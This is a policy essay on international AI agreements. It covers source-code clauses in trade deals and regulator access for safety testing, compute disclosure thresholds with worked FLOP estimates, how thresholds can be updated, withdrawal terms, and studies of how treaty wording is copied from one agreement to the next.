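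*Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade policy newsletter Most Favoured Nation, quotes a note of 9 April 2021 in which the European Commission's trade department asked colleagues to narrow the draft AI Act to match the EU-UK agreement. The department wanted them to delete references to "full" access to source code for auditors and market authorities, allow auditors access only to check whether a high-risk system complied with the Act, and add confidentiality duties. The Commission made all these changes before publishing its proposal later that month.

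These documents are good evidence that a trade clause can shape a law before anyone sues, but weaker evidence that it prevents oversight. Under the final Act, market authorities and the AI Office can still obtain source code in some circumstances. Confidentiality duties would also have been sensible without a trade agreement. A smaller country with less legal expertise might give up more, perhaps dropping a testing requirement altogether to avoid a dispute with a large trading partner.

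The main reply to Irion is that the newer exceptions give regulators what they need, and that other laws protect developers' secrets poorly. Mahusin and Prilliadi explain that copyright does not protect the ideas behind a program, patents expire, and patent offices may consider some machine learning too abstract to patent. Developers therefore rely mainly on secrecy, which one careless disclosure can destroy. They also distinguish access from disclosure, since an official can examine code on a secure computer without publishing it or taking a copy.

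Jones and colleagues doubt that the clause adds much protection. Governments that force companies to disclose code have not agreed to it, and a company normally can't enforce a trade agreement itself, though it can sue under trade-secret law. Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop the clause and strengthen the trade-secret rules. Their argument is persuasive for agreements between countries with reliable courts. The clause is more useful where a foreign company could not expect a fair hearing, because the company's own government can enforce it.

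### China and Southeast Asia

China opposed the clause in the World Trade Organization talks, according to Irion, and the large Asia-Pacific trade agreement it signed in 2020 does not contain one. In 2021 it applied to join the Trans-Pacific agreement, which does contain one, but its own disclosure rules are an obstacle. In 2014 Chinese regulators told banks to buy technology from suppliers who had filed their source code with the government, though they suspended the rule the next year after foreign protests. The 2023 measures on generative AI may be compatible with the Trans-Pacific text, because the explanations officials can demand are not source code. But if officials treated code as part of the technical help that companies must also give, and refused to let a company operate without it, China would have no specific exception to rely on. It would have to limit its officials' discretion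 or persuade the existing members to accept a broad security exception.

China could still sign an evaluation agreement. If anything, the lack of a source-code clause makes it easier for China to demand access. Foreign developers would have more reason to fear that a safety test was a way to obtain their technology, so the evaluation agreement itself would need to protect them.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was negotiating a digital economy agreement when Mahusin and Prilliadi published their advice in December 2025. They recommend a basic ban on demanding source code as a condition of market access, with an explicit provision giving regulators and courts access before and after release. If the ban extends to algorithms, they want negotiators to ensure it does not obstruct oversight. They would exclude open-source licences and voluntary contracts from the ban and have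 negotiators decide explicitly whether to exempt government purchasing. Indonesia already requires suppliers of customised public-sector software to provide the code or deposit it with a third party, so a ban without a purchasing exemption could conflict with its law.

Their approach would suit AI testing well, but some members would still be bound by stricter commitments in other agreements. Malaysia belongs to the Trans-Pacific agreement and signed its reciprocal trade agreement with the US on 26 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Malaysia signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Even if ASEAN allowed routine testing, Malaysia could have less freedom to test an American or Japanese model than an Indonesian one.

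### A saving clause

A saving clause states that one agreement does not prevent what another allows. Jones and colleagues point to a useful precedent in the EU-New Zealand trade agreement, under which nothing "shall affect the protection of personal data and privacy" provided by each side's measures. An equivalent for AI safety would be short and strong, but it would let a government describe almost any demand for code as a safety measure. The model clause below is narrower, covering only access under the evaluation clause.

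> **This is an illustrative clause that no government has proposed or adopted.**
>
> **Article Z: Relationship with trade agreements**
>
> 1. Between the Parties, a rule in another agreement against requiring source code, technology or proprietary knowledge shall not prevent a Party from requiring access under Article Y. This applies before and after a model's release, whether or not the Party suspects a breach of its law.
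>
> 2. Under any such rule, [queries] [queries and fine-tuning] [queries, fine-tuning and inspection of weights] do not count as access to source code, technology or proprietary knowledge.
>
> 3. A Party may require access for its own authorities or for an approved tester.
>
> 4. A Party shall require only the access that the evaluation needs and shall apply the same tests to comparable domestic models. It shall ensure that nobody uses the developer's confidential information for commercial purposes.

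Paragraph 1 settles the argument about routine testing. Paragraph 2 also helps when a government requests access outside Article Y. Paragraph 3 covers institutes and non-profits that are not regulators, and paragraph 4 gives developers the protection that the source-code clause was meant to provide.

Article Z applies only "between the Parties" because two states cannot cancel the rights of a third. If the UK and Australia adopted it, they could rely on it against each other, but Japan, which is in the Trans-Pacific agreement with both, could still object if either demanded a Japanese company's code. A later trade agreement could also undo the clause, because the Vienna Convention generally gives priority to the later of two conflicting treaties between the same states. Negotiators should therefore repeat the clause in each new trade agreement and add it to old ones when they come up for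 review.

A tribunal would still have to decide whether a test really needed the access the government demanded. A developer's home state might argue that querying the model with its safeguards off would have answered the question, and that the demand for weights was an excuse to study them. If the testing country had no frontier developer of its own, the tribunal would have no comparable domestic model to use in judging whether the treatment was equal. After a leak, it would have to judge whether the tester's security had been good enough, probably with help from technical advisers.

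The US reciprocal agreements don't provide for a tribunal to settle these questions. If the US thinks a partner has broken its promise, it should consult the partner "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. The agreements also generally leave the US free to impose tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade or national security. A partner that wanted to test American models would need the US to agree to Article Z, and would still depend on the US to interpret it fairly.

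## Compute disclosure clauses and how their thresholds are kept current

A government can learn a lot about a foreign AI project without seeing any code. Large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, and the companies that supply these keep records. A compute disclosure clause requires governments to share some of those records. Drafters have to choose which figures to ask for, how other parties can check them, and how to update the thresholds as developers learn to do more with each chip.

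### Chips, data centres and training runs

A clause can require a register of chips, a declaration of data centres or a report of each large training run.

| Disclosure | Who holds the figure | How another party could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Chip makers, distributors, cloud companies and other owners | Compare the register with sales records; visit and count |
| Declaration of data centres | Operators, electricity suppliers, planning authorities | Satellite and heat images; electricity use; visits |
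| Report of training runs | The developer; a cloud company also knows how many chips it rented out and for how long | Compare the report with the chips and dates; read the logs; rerun part of the work |

Chips are fairly easy to trace because few companies make them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. If sales to a country exceed the chips in its register, other governments can ask where the rest went. This check works less well for smuggled chips and those that China makes itself.

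A training run leaves few traces outside the developer's systems. Electricity use and network traffic give some clues about whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, but they don't show what the new model will be able to do.

### From chips to FLOP

A simple formula connects the chips with the size of a training run:

**FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds**

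Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the training achieves. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.9 days (250,000 seconds) and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. In 90 days they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

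The table gives the times for smaller clusters at the same speed and utilisation. The last column is Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily other governments could find a data centre of that size.

| Chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | Intelligence services could probably find it |
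| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years | Finding anything smaller may be quite difficult |

A high threshold is therefore easier to police than a low one. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP within a year takes about 8,000 of these chips, close to the number that intelligence services could probably detect. A developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month with 1,000. A developer could also spread one run across several small sites, and Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that would make this easier.

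Outsiders can only roughly estimate the compute used because they don't know the utilisation or the number format. At 30% utilisation, the 100,000 chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. At 50%, in an 8-bit format that an H100 handles about twice as fast, the total would be about 7.8 × 10²⁶. An estimate this rough could be enough to expose a report ten times too low, but not to prove that a run reported at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP had passed 10²⁶.

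### What a partial clause would miss

If a clause covers only chips, other governments learn how much computing power a country has but not how it is used. The register would look the same whether the 100,000 chips spent 90 days training one model with 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, training 31 models with 10²⁵ FLOP each, or only serving customers.

If a clause covers only training runs, other governments have nothing to check the reports against, so they cannot tell whether a government that reports no large runs has none or whether its developers have hidden them. If the clause also requires a register, a report of a single 10²⁵ FLOP run would account for about three of the 90 days. Other parties would then know to ask what the chips did for the other 87, though the developer may have a good answer.

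Declarations of data centres let inspectors check the register by telling them where to go to count the chips. They also help when a company in one country rents chips in another. The host state knows about the chips and the developer's state may know about the run, so each should name the data centre in its report so that the two reports can be matched.

### The numbers in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, requires all three kinds of disclosure. It measures a cluster's computing speed in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips needed to match that speed.

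| Subject | Number | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report before it starts; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Keep it in a declared, monitored facility |
| First chip register | Within 120 days of entry into force | Give the location, type and number of chips, their connections and, where available, serial numbers |
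| Later registers | At least every 90 days | Update the figures |
| Moving chips | At least 14 days beforehand | Give notice and wait for approval |

The limit on further training deals with models that developers finished before the treaty. Many of these models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and anyone can download some of them. A treaty can't recall downloaded copies, but it can forbid large improvements to them.

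The draft's chip and training thresholds are designed to work together. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, training in 8-bit at 50% utilisation, would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore pass the first threshold, but reaching the second would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected.

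Reports of training runs must include all the training code and data. That is far more than another government needs to check the size of a run, and it could conflict with a trade agreement's source-code clause if the developer is foreign-owned. The draft's two versions also differ on who sees the reports. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the US and China receive everything the treaty's technical body learns. In the version that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, the agency keeps reports of declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, and a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. A company would probably prefer the second version, but under it the US and China would have to trust the agency to spot violations.

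### Thresholds in EU and Californian law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring the strictest duties if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties if it is as capable as those above.

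California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" towards its 10²⁶ threshold, including those used for later fine-tuning and other major changes. The threshold only determines which developers the law covers. The law does not require them to report each run to the state, so California would have little to pass on under a compute disclosure clause.

Treaty proposals generally use lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists proposals that start at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest is from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), which would regulate models above 10²¹ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. The 100,000 chips in the example would pass 10²¹ FLOP in 25 seconds, and 16 of them would pass it in less than two days. A duty to report every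 such run abroad would produce a very large number of reports about harmless models.

Drafters also have to say how to count an operation. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training in shorter formats, so a literal reading could exclude most of a modern training run. Scher and colleagues count the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the total in the format the developer used. California also counts integer operations, which closes the loophole left by counting only floating-point operations.

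### Whether compute tracks danger

More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, but efficiency gains weaken the connection. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years to cover equally capable models. Progress can also come in jumps. The research behind the threefold figure found that the transformer, the design used in today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. The estimates date from 2024, so the current rate may differ.

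Meanwhile, companies keep buying more chips, so more of their runs pass any fixed threshold. The threshold can therefore become too low for a government that wants reports on only the largest projects, and too high for one that wants reports on every model with a certain dangerous ability. Governments should agree which of these they want reported before they argue about the number.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses much more compute to answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would fall well below the EU and Californian thresholds. Ansari also cites research on other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning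 a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind leading models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. If so, a threshold between the two figures would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5. A threshold below both figures would have covered both models, which is a reason not to set the threshold just under the largest current training run.

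The main reply is that compute remains much easier to count than capability. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Among the proposed alternatives, training data quality has no standard measure, and the number of parameters (the learned values in a model) is harder to monitor than chips. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict it before training, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP.

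This reply is convincing if the threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look, but much weaker if governments treat every model below it as safe. A clause could therefore add a second trigger that requires reporting any model that shows a dangerous ability in a test, however little compute it took to train. The EU's power to designate smaller models works in a similar way.

Drafters could also require reports on the compute that developers use to run their models. But Ansari rated twenty ways of governing this use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that wanted to cheat. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second person checked seven of them. Even so, rival states should expect to take such reports mostly on trust.

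### Four ways to update a threshold

Governments can change a threshold by amending the treaty, revising a technical annex or leaving the decision to experts. They can also set the threshold to expire, so that they have to agree on a new one. The table shows how far the threshold would lag behind efficiency gains under each method, assuming the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year. The delays shown for each method are examples.

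| Method | Example of the delay | Fall in compute needed meanwhile | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty amendment | Three years for ratification | 27-fold | Usually each party, at least for itself |
| Technical annex | Yearly review, then 90 days for objections | About fourfold | Any party with a right to object |
| Expert body | One month | About 10% | The experts, and whoever can overrule them |
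| Expiry | Five years | 243-fold | Any party that refuses to renew |

Amending the agreement is the slowest way to update a threshold, unless a few states can amend it for everyone. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows this by requiring only the Executive Council's agreement to amendments. The Council's initial members are the US and China, and other parties may only make recommendations. The US and China could act quickly, but many parliaments would object to new duties that their governments had no vote on.

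A technical annex is a compromise between speed and control, and domestic laws use similar arrangements. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by itself, though the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object. California is more cautious and lets only the legislature change its threshold, though from 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

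Miotti's draft treaty has states meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the upper threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, suggest more frequent reviews, as often as every couple of months.

An expert body can update thresholds fastest. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the US or China could therefore end the change by blocking approval. In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, a council majority could keep the change even if the US or China objected.

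Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, explains why governments may not want to leave such decisions to experts. An expert council might be more or less cautious than the governments that appointed it, or care more about rogue AI when a government cares more about unemployment. Finke is discussing a cap on training, where an expert decision could stop a national project. Lowering the threshold in a disclosure clause adds paperwork but doesn't stop any project, so governments can give experts more freedom.

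Expiry forces governments to review the threshold, but it can't make them agree. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments used the extension, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. An expiry date can also encourage companies to prepare for the day the restrictions end, as Finke warns. A chip register would reveal some of these preparations, if it doesn't expire on the same day.

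The threshold in a disclosure clause probably works best in an annex that experts review every six months, with 60 days for governments to object to a change. At the estimated rate, the compute needed for a given ability would roughly halve over the eight months that the review interval and objection period add up to. If a government objects, the old threshold should remain in force, so that blocking a change doesn't end the duty to report.

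### Leaving the agreement

Finke surveyed how arms-control and environmental treaties end. None of them includes a condition, such as the danger having been removed, that would end the treaty altogether. Most instead set rules for a state that wants to leave early. Several arms-control treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its "supreme interests", and the state largely judges this for itself. The notice it must give varies widely between treaties.

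| Agreement or proposal | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention; nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty; START (1991); Miotti's draft | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, after its first three years; Scher and colleagues' draft | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |

Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.

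Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from a treaty that caps training compute. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members would want to be free of the cap before that country caught up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke chose the same length for the notice period. The argument assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent such a project. If a frontier data centre were built faster, the notice period would need to be shorter.

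A four-month notice period is at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer notice. Four months would not be unusual, but the comparison doesn't show that it would be right for AI.

Besides the notice period, Finke's plan sets a five-year term for the agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

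A disclosure clause can reasonably have a longer notice period for withdrawal than a cap, because a state that fears a rival may urgently need to escape a cap, while reporting its chips doesn't slow its work. Four months would be useful, because a state that updates its register every 90 days would owe at least one more update before it left. Twelve months would give the other states several updates and more time to find other ways to monitor it. Scher and colleagues also require twelve months, but their draft makes the departing state give up or disable its large chip clusters, which they admit goes beyond the precedents they found. Few governments would accept that in an agreement that only requires disclosure.

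A treaty without a withdrawal article can be hard to leave. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally can't withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. Some governments might refuse to join on those terms.

### A specimen clause

> **This specimen is for illustration only. No government has proposed or adopted it.**
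>
> **Article W: Disclosure of computing power**
>
> 1. Within [120] days of entry into force, and every [90] [180] days after that, each Party shall give the other Parties a register of the AI chips in every cluster on its territory above the size in Annex D.
>
> 2. The register shall give the [exact location] [region] and electricity supply of each data centre that holds such a cluster.
>
> 3. Each Party shall report every training run by a developer under its jurisdiction above the level in Annex D [30 days before it starts] [within 14 days after it ends]. The report shall name the developer and the data centre and give the number of chips, the dates and the total FLOP. Further training of the same model counts towards the total.
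>
> 4. A Party that doubts a figure may request [the records behind it] [a visit to count the chips].
>
> 5. An expert committee shall review Annex D every [six] [twelve] months. A change takes effect after [60] days unless [any Party] [one third of the Parties] objects. If a change is blocked, the existing figures remain in force.
>
> 6. A Party may withdraw from this Article on [four] [twelve] months' notice. It shall report every run that starts before the notice period ends.

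The exact location in paragraph 2 helps saboteurs as well as inspectors. The 1991 START treaty had a similar problem with missile sites, and the two sides exchanged the coordinates under a classified agreement. Parties to an AI agreement could do the same and publish only national totals.

In paragraph 3, advance notice gives other governments time to ask for a test, but it reveals a company's plans, which may change partway through the run. A report after the run is more accurate, but by then the company may already be using the model internally. With the 100,000 chips in the example, even a report sent 30 days after the start would arrive just after a 10²⁶ FLOP run had finished.

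Rivals would probably begin with the records in paragraph 4 and resist visits. Scher and colleagues' draft shows how a stronger clause might allow visits but limit the intrusion. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it would face no more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and the members of the team would need its approval.

Military data centres are the hardest case. If the clause leaves them out, a government can move chips to its defence ministry and stop reporting them. If it includes them, the register may reveal military plans. Scher and colleagues would keep them under the treaty but allow less physical access and more automatic monitoring. For a first agreement, governments could include military chips in the national total without saying where they are. Other parties couldn't count those chips, but they could compare the total with known sales.

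## How treaty wording is copied from one agreement to the next

A model clause has no effect until governments put it into an agreement. Trade negotiators constantly reuse old wording, and not always carefully. In 2008 Canada signed a trade agreement with Peru whose annexes on government purchasing included a "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was also negotiating a trade agreement with Colombia, which it signed a week later. In *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?*, Allee and Elsig (2015) take the mistake as a sign of sloppy copying between treaties.

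Copying has four common explanations. A powerful state may insist on its own text, or a small ministry may have too few lawyers to write one. Negotiators on both sides may want to save time. A disaster can make governments want an agreement so quickly that they take whatever draft exists, as they did with nuclear notification after Chernobyl. Someone drafting AI clauses needs to know which of these matters most, because a clear and complete draft could spread without Washington or Beijing if states copy mainly for convenience, but has to suit those two first if they copy mainly under pressure from powerful states.

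### How researchers measure copying

Most researchers compare short runs of consecutive words, much as plagiarism software does. Take three sentences:

- **A:** Each Party shall promptly notify the other Party of any serious incident.
- **B:** Each Party shall promptly notify the other Party of any nuclear accident.
- **C:** Each Party should promptly notify the other Party of any serious incident.

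Each sentence has twelve words and therefore eight overlapping runs of five words. In A, the first run is "each party shall promptly notify" and the second is "party shall promptly notify the". A and B share six runs, because only the last two contain a word that differs. A and C share five, because "shall" appears in three of A's runs.

| Measure | How it works | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
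| Share of words | Words that fall inside a shared run, divided by all the words | 10 of 12, or 83% | 9 of 12, or 75% |
| Cosine similarity | Here, shared runs divided by the eight runs in each sentence | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Jaccard similarity | Shared runs divided by all the different runs in either sentence | 6 of 10, or 0.60 | 5 of 11, or 0.45 |

A researcher could thus call A and B 83%, 75% or 60% alike, so percentages from studies that use different measures aren't comparable.

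The example also shows a more serious limit, which is that similarity scores can miss a change in legal force. A and B impose the same kind of duty on different subjects, while C turns the duty into a recommendation. In a real treaty, that change would barely affect the score. An article of 300 words has 296 runs of five words, and one changed word affects at most five of them, so more than 98% would still match. Alschner, Seiermann and Skougarevskiy (2017), in *Text-as-Data Analysis of Preferential Trade Agreements*, give "shall" and "should" as an example of this problem and suggest combining similarity scores with legal reading.

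### How much of a trade agreement is old text

Allee and Elsig compared 211 English-language bilateral trade agreements signed between 1954 and 2009. They removed most annexes and counted a match wherever at least five consecutive words were the same. For each agreement, they found the earlier or same-year treaty with the most text in common. The median agreement took 69% of its text from that treaty. The most common share was between 85% and 89%, and Albania's 2003 agreements with Bosnia and Herzegovina and with Moldova reached 99%.

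Stock phrases don't explain this overlap, since the average fell by about ten percentage points when Allee and Elsig counted only whole matching sentences. They left out the longest treaties, which their software could not handle in bulk, and recent trade agreements tend to be long. However, their published 2019 version covers several hundred agreements and reaches a similar result. Its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?*, reports that at least 100 agreements take 80% or more of their contents from one earlier treaty. The figures are even higher for important chapters.

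Kim (2015), in *The Language of Institutional Design*, found that two trade agreements share less than 4% of their text on average, even though she counted runs of only four words. (Her paper gives the sample as 416 agreements in one place and 317 in another.) Both her result and Allee and Elsig's can be right, because Kim compared every agreement with every other, while Allee and Elsig looked for the closest match. Suppose a new treaty takes 80% of its text from one of 100 earlier treaties and shares 2% with each of the other 99. It shares 80% with its closest match but only 2.8% on average.

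Kim also kept the annexes, which hold tariff lists, reservations and exceptions. She thinks they contain much of the variation. Negotiators may copy an article and then bargain over what it covers. The same could happen with AI incident clauses that set the harm level in an annex.

Copying tends to stay within groups of countries. Alschner and colleagues compared 414 trade agreements by runs of five characters and found three large families. The most uniform consists of 129 agreements, mostly from the 1990s, among Eastern European countries or between them and partners such as the EU. Bilateral investment treaties have an average similarity of 43%, compared with 32% for trade agreements. They deal with one subject, and many governments start each one from a published model treaty. Britain's investment treaties, more than a hundred of them over 35 years, are 70% alike.

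Convergence also varies by subject. Telecommunications chapters have come to use similar wording, but in electronic commerce the US, Canada and Australia each developed their own. Electronic commerce is the subject in the study closest to AI, and its divergence suggests that a new technical field can easily end up with several templates.

### Whose text the parties use

The Trans-Pacific Partnership seems to be a clear case of a powerful country getting its wording copied. President Obama had argued that the agreement would let the US, rather than China, write the rules of trade. Allee and Lugg (2016) tested this claim in *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?* by comparing the agreement with 74 earlier ones that its members had signed. The ten closest matches were all US agreements, according to an extract in *Who Wrote the TPP?* (2016), and the most controversial chapters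 drew heavily on US texts. The other eleven countries kept most of this wording after the US left, so treaty wording can stay in use after the country that wrote it stops supporting it.

A single agreement can't show whether large economies usually get the wording they prefer, so Lugg, Lund and colleagues (2019), in *Determining the Authorship of Preferential Trade Agreements*, built a statistical model of 493 agreements. The model infers each country's preferred topics and words from its treaties, then estimates how much of each agreement reflects each party's preferences. By this estimate, US preferences account for about 94% of its agreement with Colombia, but only 41% of the North American agreement with Canada and Mexico. India's preferences account for 70% of its agreement with South Korea and 11% of its agreement with Japan. Across the sample, the party with the larger economy tended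 to supply more of the text. Negotiating capacity, measured by the size of a country's mission to the World Trade Organization, made no clear difference.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Lugg and colleagues estimate that a country writes about five percentage points more of the text for every $100 billion by which its economy exceeds its partners'. The American economy was more than $10 trillion larger than Colombia's, which would give the US more than 500 extra points, although no country can write more than 100% of a text. The model also attributes text only to the parties to an agreement, so a sentence that both took from a World Trade Organization text is still attributed to one of them.

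Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, favour convenience as the explanation for copied wording. They extracted the clauses on labour (found in 135 agreements) and the environment (found in 107) from 348 trade agreements from 1989 to 2009. They removed country names, compared runs of five words and treated two clauses as linked if their cosine similarity was at least 0.5. For instance, a labour clause that the US agreed with Jordan in 2000 and a later one with Central America and the Dominican Republic have a similarity of 0.65.

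They then tested what makes a link more likely. Wording that many agreements already used was more likely to be copied again. If two agreements had no party in common, the odds of a link were about 80% lower for labour clauses and 88% lower for environmental ones. Each extra year between two agreements cut the odds for labour clauses by about a fifth. The presence of rich countries made no clear difference. A poor country that had signed a clause once was about as likely as a rich one to bring it to its next negotiation. But a check that used the twenty largest economies instead of income did find an effect for labour clauses.

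Labour and environmental clauses in trade agreements are often vague, and Peacock and colleagues suggest that powerful states may care less about wording that commits nobody to much. They leave open whether power matters more when the text is precise and binding. A duty to report an AI incident within 24 hours, or to let a foreign tester run a model with its safeguards off, is much closer to that kind of text. Their finding is therefore better evidence about AI clauses that promise cooperation on testing methods than about clauses that give foreign testers access to a model.

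The studies are easier to reconcile if convenience explains why negotiators reuse old text and power helps decide whose text they use. The 2019 article by Allee and Elsig fits this explanation. It found the most copying among governments with little capacity, which relied on existing templates, and among powerful governments, which spread their own. Many of the countries that copied most in the 2015 draft were Eastern European countries in political and economic transition, with many agreements to conclude and few experienced negotiators. Alschner and colleagues add that such countries can make their treaties consistent by following regional practice, without a great power dictating the wording.

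When two strong parties disagree, neither will readily accept the other's draft. Lechner, in *Where to Pick From?*, models this and tests the predictions on trade agreements and investment treaties from 1945 to 2018. Parties prefer to copy their own past treaties, but when their bargaining power is similar or their positions are far apart, they are more likely to borrow from a treaty that neither wrote. Neither side likes that text best, but both prefer it to starting from nothing or failing to agree.

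If the pattern holds for AI, the US and China are more likely to agree on wording adapted from an older treaty or an international body than on an American or Chinese model. A neutral research institute could also supply a draft, though the treaties Lechner studied don't show whether governments would accept it. Peacock and colleagues also raise the possibility that governments copy less in new fields, where they have little experience and don't yet understand the problem well.

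### What copying costs and what it can't prove

None of these studies measures whether governments keep their promises. A clause that appears in fifty agreements may be popular because it works, or because governments can ignore it without consequence. Peacock and colleagues looked for signs that governments include environmental clauses for appearance. In one of their main models, these clauses were more likely to match when the richest party's greenhouse gas emissions were growing faster. The effect was small and disappeared in most other versions of the test, so it is only weak evidence that governments do this.

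When nobody examines the default text, copying spreads any problem in it to every treaty that repeats it. In 1994 and 1995 Romania signed more than one investment treaty a month, which it could hardly have done without ready-made wording. Such treaties commonly let foreign investors take a government to arbitration. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the arbitration clause in a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia was incompatible with EU law. Other treaties between member states had similar clauses, and two years later governments agreed to end more than a hundred of these treaties.

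Officials who have defended a text in several negotiations may also come to believe in it, and lawyers like words that tribunals have already interpreted. These are good reasons to keep a clause that works, but they also make it harder to replace a clause that has stopped working. Weak ministries face the greatest risk because they are the most likely both to need a template and to lack someone who can spot its flaws.

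Drafters of AI agreements can reduce the damage from copying by having several agreements share one technical annex, so that a joint committee can update them all with a single decision. Tax officials instead wrote a multilateral convention that can change the wording of many existing tax treaties at once. Such changes are much easier when the treaties resemble each other, which is one advantage of copying.

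### Three templates outside trade

Trade agreements have little in common with AI clauses, but three older templates are closer in subject. One requires rival navies to discuss accidents, another gives nuclear inspectors deeper access, and the third requires governments to collect information from private firms and send it abroad.

| | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Model Additional Protocol | Model tax information agreement |
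|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 1972 | 1997 | 2002 |
| What prompted it | Collisions and harassment between US and Soviet forces | Iraq's secret nuclear programme, exposed in 1991 | A campaign by rich countries against tax havens |
| Spread | About a dozen states with the Soviet Union or Russia, mostly from 1986 to 1994 | About 100 states by 2010 and more than 140 by 2025 | A few dozen agreements by the end of 2008, then well over 100 in 2009 |
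| Pressure to join | Little | Diplomacy, and conditions on nuclear trade | The threat of an international blacklist |
| Notable refusals | China, which has no such agreement with the US | Brazil, Argentina and Egypt | Panama, which held out until 2010 |

### Incidents at sea

In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The US proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and the two governments signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

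The text is short and practical. Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessels. Each country must warn mariners about dangerous activities on the high seas, normally three to five days ahead. The navies exchange information about collisions through their attachés and meet every year to review how the agreement is working. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused. The parties left the question to a committee, which never settled it. An AI agreement could postpone a disputed threshold in the same way, as long as the rest of the text works without it.

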